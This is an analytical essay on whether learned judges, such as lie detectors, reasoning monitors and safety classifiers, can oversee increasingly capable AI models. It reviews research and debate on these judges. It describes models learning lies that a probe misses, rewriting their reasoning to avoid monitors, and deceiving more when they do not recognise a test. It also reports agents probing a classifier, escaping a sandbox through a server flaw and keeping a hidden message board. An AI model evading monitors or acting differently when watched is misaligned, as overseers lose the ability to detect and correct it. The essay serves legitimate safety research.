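A developer with a working lie detector may want to use it to train a model to stop lying, which makes the detector a target of optimisation. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on a task with clear ground truth. The model receives several facts, including an awkward one, and a question about it. For example, an app has shown unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the given facts.

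They trained a linear probe on 5% of about 65,000 examples and used it to label the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model can't tell which ones, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The average lie earns more than the truth only when t is below one-third. Yet some models became overwhelmingly deceptive with detectors that caught well over half of the lies. At a catch rate of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1, but a lie of a kind that the detector always misses still earns 2, and the models had learned to tell lies of that kind during training.

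Whether the model found ways past the detector depended partly on how much it explored. The training method GRPO has the model write several new answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. DPO instead trains the model on pairs of answers written in advance, so the model has much less opportunity to discover what gets past the detector.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Answers that were lies after training |
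|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of answers that were lies jumped to more than 85% once the detector's catch rate dropped below about 70–75%. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, also mattered because the starting model was mostly honest. When the catch rate was about 70%, a weak penalty led to roughly 90% undetected lies, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The penalty made much less difference when the catch rate was about 90%.

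Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a catch rate above 90%, limited exploration, a strong penalty and a separate detector that isn't used in training. The separate detector may be able to find evasion. In the run with 93% lies, most answers scored just low enough to pass but still well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught many of them.

The main results come from one data set and a model with 8 billion weights, so the exact cut-offs probably won't hold for other data or models. The experiment also made evasion harder, because the detector always read the original model's activations and training could change only the wording of an answer. If a detector instead reads the activations of the model being trained, training can change those too. Kumar cites a 2025 experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which training reduced a probe's scores to chance while the model went on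 deceiving.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Having another model read that reasoning for signs of deception is one of the strongest detection methods available. Smith and colleagues argue that current models struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing about it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on models trained to lie, a judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82%. This figure overstates the judge's ability, because the team deliberately built models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

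A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its answer, so a detector tested only on deceptions that appear in the reasoning may fail on those that don't. Penalising flagged reasoning during training can also hide misconduct without ending it. According to Cundy and Gleave, Baker and colleagues found this in 2025, when a model's reasoning changed to avoid the monitor.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessors. The company doesn't show graders its models' reasoning. This avoids directly rewarding reasoning that merely looks innocent, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. Smith and colleagues point out that more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

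### What length adds

Longer tasks make a deception detector harder to build and test, though they don't necessarily make models more deceptive. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of turns and the number of deceptive runs.

Suppose one long run in 10,000 contains strategic deception, and a detector catches 73% of those runs while flagging 1% of honest ones. The detector would raise about 137 false alarms for every correct flag. Collecting 100 natural examples to test it would take about a million runs, and somebody would have to find the deceptive ones without relying on the detector.

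The consequences may also come much later than complaints about a spam filter do. The refund flaw could sit in the shop's software for three months before a customer used it, and until then the run would probably count as honest in the training data.

A long run produces a lot of data but very few independent examples. If an agent hides one flaw over 5,000 steps, a researcher has 5,000 sets of activations from a single deception. Even with their large benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested the probe for false claims on only 37 deceptive runs. The probe caught 7 of them, or 18.9%, which is compatible with a true catch rate of anywhere from about 8% to 35%.

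### Models that recognise tests

Researchers create most of their examples of deception in tests, and models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both and asked which were which. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three leading companies did best. The scores depend on which models wrote the real-use transcripts, because every one of the 12 models found those by Claude models more realistic. This can change their ranking, and the researchers partly corrected for it.

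A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or behave differently. But *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it.

Suppose a model would deceive in 5% of suitable real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see deception in only 1% of tests. All their examples of deception would come from tests the model hadn't recognised, and a detector trained on those examples might not work on deception by a model that knows it is being watched.

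Developers often look for remarks from a model such as "this seems to be a test". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a new model, compares how often such remarks appear in safety tests and in real use. It warns that the absence of these remarks doesn't show that a model is unaware of being tested.

More realistic tests help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many dangerous behaviours are possible only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the details are.

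### Whether a long deception gives itself away

A longer task may also help the detector. An agent that hides a flaw for a month has to keep its reports, answers and actions consistent, and each one is another chance to catch it. Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to keep a hidden goal in mind across many separate tasks, which would give a belief detector more to find.

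If a detector has a 10% chance of catching a deception at each of 50 checks, and the checks are independent, it will catch 99.5% of deceptions (1 − 0.9^50). But the same detector is checking the same agent each time, so its mistakes are likely to repeat. Suppose instead that it always misses 70% of deceptions and has a one-in-three chance per check of catching each of the rest. The average chance per check is still 10%, but 50 checks catch only 30% of deceptions, and increasing the number to 5,000 doesn't help.

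A standard formula gives the number of independent checks that n correlated ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between checks. In this example ρ is about 0.26, so the 50 checks are worth about 3.7. The formula is exact for averages and only approximate here, but 3.7 independent checks would catch 32%, close to the true 30%. The extra checks also add false alarms.

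Combining different kinds of checks works better than repeating one. Suppose an operator uses five methods, such as a probe, a monitor of written reasoning and a comparison of reports with records. If each catches 30% of deceptions over the whole run, and their misses are independent, together they catch 83%. The operator would have to measure how much the misses overlap, which again requires reliable examples of deception.

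Some deceptions also take little effort to maintain. After leaving out the check on earlier refunds, the agent could do honest work for the rest of the month without mentioning refunds again. Most later checks would then find nothing because the work they covered would be honest. A reviewer can change that by asking whether the limit covers repeated refunds. The agent must then admit the flaw, fix it or make a claim that two £60 refunds on a £100 order would disprove.

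## The dispute over whether the successes carry over

Researchers mostly accept the same results about learned judges but extrapolate from different ones. Filters have held off spammers for decades, and red-teamers found only one serious hole in Anthropic's latest jailbreak classifiers. These attackers were people, or programs much simpler than the models that developers now want to judge. Researchers disagree about whether the successes will extend to those models. Security researchers tend to ask what other safeguards are in place when a judge fails.

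### The case that judges can keep up

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the optimistic case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which concerns making AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of his case rests on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in. Most computer scientists also believe that some problems have solutions quick to check but very slow to find. If evaluation is generally easier, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI whose work they are judging. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike called this a common theme of scalable oversight.

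His evidence that the principle holds for research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Two committees that judged the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. But if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed on 62.5% (0.25² + 0.75²), so 77% is only about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two committees can also agree because they missed the same flaw.

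Leike himself listed exceptions to the principle. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture is easier than recognising one in encrypted data. Shoppers can't test nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor ones. His most important exception is work designed to deceive, which may be much harder to check than honest work. If a program is too dangerous to run before somebody has reviewed it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike still maintained that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

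John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that the argument from computer science that checking a solution is easier than finding one proves less than it seems to. The best-known examples come from a class of problems called NP, which includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding a solution. For example, it is easy to write a program that stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

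A judge can avoid having to check every possible program by rejecting any work that comes without evidence a person can follow. Leike suggests rejecting code that relies on a model's unexplained hunch that a number is prime, even if the hunch is right. Developers would then lose some good work, with the amount depending on how often a model is right but can't explain why.

Leike's aim is also narrower than judging every future system. Developers need only build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. That model could then work out how to oversee stronger ones.

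Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's essay "AI Is Easy to Control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Byrnes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose noted that developers can change a network's weights directly, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like, none of which they could do with a person. They expected each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next. They also argued that jailbreaks are a way of controlling AI, since the person writing the prompt gets the model to obey. This argument doesn't help a developer whose classifier has failed, but it distinguishes a user misusing a model from a model acting on its own. A critic replied in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* that people worried about extinction don't base their case on jailbreaks.

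Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more optimistic about current models than the earlier essay but describes little progress on the hardest judging problem. This optimism rests mainly on automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025. The evidence therefore comes from a learned judge, which Leike calls very imperfect but the best measure available.

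Leike's team spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success, but made little progress. He thinks developers can work around this by measuring the parts of alignment research that do have clear tests. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also treats some parts of the research as easier to evaluate than others. Where a model lacks good judgement about which ideas to pursue, Leike suggests letting it try many and filtering the results. But filtering selects for whatever the judge approves, and if good ideas are rare enough, most of those that pass will be bad. He also suggests repeating the most interesting experiments, which would remove flukes but not mistakes in an experiment's design.

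### The case that training finds the gaps

*AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons for thinking that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. In one item, Yudkowsky argues that training a model against a detector of bad intentions partly improves the intentions and partly makes bad ones harder to detect. The detector's score improves in both cases, so it can't show which has happened. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment produced both outcomes with the same training method, depending on how many lies the detector caught.

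Yudkowsky also doubts that developers can get the correct labels that a better detector would need. People make systematic errors, so a model that learns perfectly from their approval also learns what fools them. Developers also have to train a model while it is too weak to be dangerous, then rely on that training when the model is strong enough to have options it never had before. He thinks researchers would solve these problems if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

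In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI argued that a powerful model can be expected to exploit the models used to align it. Most alignment plans rely on a second model, which they call a helper, to train or check the powerful one. Every machine learning system they knew of that did a non-trivial task had either failed against a well-resourced attacker or never faced one, so they expected helpers to be exploitable too.

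Gleave's team defined the problem as solved when nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Their subjective estimates were a 20% chance of solving it before AI transforms the world, 45% afterwards and 35% never. The team preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper systems are faulty, because robustness research had received a lot of attention with only modest results.

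Gleave's later research has mostly supported the warning. He worked on the Go study in which all three defences failed against new attacks, and on the lie-detector experiment. FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard is more encouraging. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models, though it used only publicly documented techniques. Yudkowsky still fears there isn't enough time, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

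### The case for using a judge as one layer

Security researchers usually assume that any single safeguard can fail, and Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues apply similar caution to language models. For images, researchers could define an attack exactly by limiting how far each pixel may change. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer, or a limit on what an attacker may type, so nobody can work out how secure a separate classifier is, even if it has done well in every test so far.

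They also describe how a defence can earn a perfect score without being secure. If it uses the same LLM judge as the evaluators and rejects everything the judge flags, the evaluators will never record a successful attack. Any harmful answers the judge misses will still get through, but they won't be counted.

This is an argument against relying on a classifier alone, but classifiers can still be useful. Carlini and Tramèr also helped to design CaMeL, whose fixed rules still apply even if a planted instruction fools one of its models.

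Rando and colleagues acknowledge two counterarguments. Stopping jailbreaks may be simpler than classifying images, because the system only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context, and doesn't need the right label for every input. Several imperfect defences may also be secure enough together. A second defence adds less if it fails on the same attacks as the first. If two defences each miss 1% of attacks independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If the second misses half of the attacks that get past the first, one in 200 does. A classifier is therefore likely to gain more from a limit on outgoing data than from a second classifier with similar training.

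### Does the model have reason and ability to exploit its judge?

Gleave and colleagues compared five ways of using a helper by rating the main model's ability and incentive to exploit the helper in each case. The ratings are their own judgement.

| How developers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a reward model that scores the main model's outputs | Medium | High | High |
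| For scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| For imitation learning, in which the main model copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| For amplification, in which a model trained by imitation tackles harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| As an auditing tool that checks the finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Training against a reward model reinforces whatever scores well, so the main model can have an incentive to exploit the reward model without planning to. Imitation gives it little such incentive because its whole task is to match the demonstrations, but Gleave's team expected imitation to reach only about human ability.

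The main model can't practise against auditing tools, which makes them look safer, but it may still have a reason to pass if it has goals of its own and suspects that a check is coming. Gleave's team also doubted that a company would abandon a very expensive model over one failed check. The company would more likely adjust the training and try again. Suppose an audit misses 5% of bad models, and each attempt produces a bad model with an independent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten passes is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even though nobody meant to train against the audit.

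The best reply is that developers control most of these conditions. They can keep some judges out of training, limit how often a model faces an audit and retrain the judge as the model changes. Leike wants highly capable systems always to face some chance of human review, even after release, so that nobody has to assume a reward model still works on new kinds of answer. DeepSeek's proof verifier remained useful under heavy training with this kind of relabelling. Developers have less control over agents, though. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 5 ran a classifier itself to find out what had triggered a block.

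A long training run with regular expert marking would test both positions. It would be evidence against the optimists if the experts' marks fell while a strong, regularly retrained judge's marks kept rising. If both sets of marks kept rising even when a capable model had every chance to explore, Gleave's high-risk ratings would look too pessimistic. DeepSeek's contest results suggest the second outcome, but mathematical flaws are unusually easy to confirm. The test would be more informative on research advice or large software projects, where checking is harder.

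### Will anyone notice in time?

Leike's approach depends on repeated improvement. Developers start with a system that barely works and a measure of whether each change helps, then replace the measure when it stops being useful. He expects models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point, so he doesn't assume any one measure will last. In 2026 he added that developers can adapt their safeguards gradually because models are improving gradually.

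Yudkowsky thinks the most dangerous failures won't appear early enough for this to work. Developers can't see how a model would deceive them until it is able to, and by then it will choose what they see. He reasons that if deception appears about as early as the average problem with very capable AI, around half of those problems will first appear after it. That fraction is a guess made without better information, but the argument requires only that some serious problems come late. He also expects abilities to grow quickly enough to break many safeguards at about the same time.

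Leike replies that the model he wants to build first would work at a human level, in a field his team knows well, so people could still understand its work. He also reports that when Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model became less aware and less misaligned. This is some evidence that the good audit results weren't just due to the model recognising the tests, though the audits still used a learned judge.

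People can understand a piece of work and still not notice what is missing from it. They approved more incorrect programs after training had made a model more persuasive. People also have to act on what they notice. At OpenAI, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the agents' message board more than a month after other staff had seen it.

Researchers could test detection by planting hidden goals in increasingly capable models and asking auditors who don't know the goals to find them. Leike's plan would look much weaker if the auditors began to miss goals they had found easily in earlier models, or if released models turned out to have hidden something that earlier audits had looked for. Steady success, including on models that recognise tests, would count against Yudkowsky's claim that developers can't see such failures coming. It wouldn't settle the matter, because he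 predicts failure at a level of ability that nobody can safely test. His position is therefore very hard to refute with evidence gathered beforehand, which is a weakness in his argument but doesn't make his conclusion false.

### Do judges improve as fast as the models they judge?

Pope and Belrose's argument depends on each generation of AI being a good enough judge of the next. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argued similarly in 2025 that today's models are already capable and well aligned enough to monitor their successors.

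In the comments on Byrnes's post, one critic accepted that the approach would work if each generation properly aligned the next. But developers may achieve only something weaker, such as safeguards that let them get useful work from models they don't trust. Those models could behave well until the work became too hard to oversee, and then the approach would fail. In reply to other objections, Belrose argued that the case for control doesn't depend on AI resembling today's language models, as long as developers can adjust the AI's internals directly. That argument doesn't explain how developers would know which adjustments to make when they can't recognise a bad answer.

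Small losses could also add up. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing on good alignment, and later generations never repair earlier failures, the chance that 20 generations all succeed is 67%. A better judge could repair an earlier judge's mistake, but a reader of Leike's 2026 essay pointed out that closely related models may make the same subtle mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes. If one family of models does most of the research and most of the checking, a mistake that the whole family makes may go unnoticed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has already found that four safety judges shared many of their errors.

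Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing how fast robustness and ordinary ability improve as models grow. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power halves a judge's errors on ordinary inputs but reduces successful attacks by only a fifth. After three such increases, ordinary errors have fallen to 12.5% of their original number and successful attacks to 51%, so an attacker now gains far more from searching for the judge's mistakes than from sending ordinary inputs.

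The evidence differs by task. The most robust CIFAR-10 image classifier of 2024 still led a 2026 ranking. By contrast, AISI's experts needed roughly 40 times as long to jailbreak one system as another released six months earlier. AISI attributes such differences mainly to companies' work on safeguards and much less to the models' general ability. This contradicts the hope that judges will become robust automatically, but shows that deliberate work can help. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) concludes that alignment is improving with capability, though not enough to match the higher stakes.

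The prospects for overseeing a stronger model look worse. Engels and colleagues predicted that a debate judge would do little better than guessing against a much stronger model. Pope and Belrose's view would gain support if judges did much better than this across several generations, on tasks they couldn't do themselves and against attackers using the newest models. If each new judge were as easy to break as the last, or easier, it would be hard to argue that control can continue indefinitely.

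### How many failures can people survive?

Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky thinks the first failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a critique of Pope and Belrose, similarly argues that developers can simulate a takeover attempt and train against it, but can't retrain after a real one succeeds.

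Gleave's team would count the problem as solved even if an attacker could still trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade, or even divert most of its resources for a while, provided the damage isn't permanent and the attacker eventually runs out of tricks. The team also gives a hopeful precedent from cryptography. For decades, codebreakers could defeat most codes, but better methods eventually put the defenders ahead. DES, an encryption standard from 1975, was broken in 1999, mainly because its keys were too short, but its successor from 2001 has not been broken so far. Classifiers might improve in the same way, but people would have to survive the failures in the meantime.

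Whether they could depends on how many attempts a judge faces and what stands behind it. If a judge misses a share m of attempts, a second barrier independently misses a share b of what remains, and there are N attempts, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − mb)^N

A judge that misses one attempt in 1,000 would let through about ten in 10,000. That hardly matters for spam but would be disastrous if each success meant stolen model weights. Adding a barrier that stops 99% of what gets past the judge would lower the chance of any success to about 10%. That risk may be acceptable for a password that the operator can change after a leak, but probably not for the weights of a dangerous model.

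Rando and colleagues' objection applies to m, because an attacker can raise it by searching and no test gives a reliable upper limit. Engineers can examine a fixed rule more directly, but b is also uncertain, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in a server meant to keep them off the internet. The case for layers would weaken if one attack regularly got past both the judge and the fixed rules. It would also weaken if somebody proved a useful limit on how often a learned judge can fail, because developers could then rely more on the judge alone.
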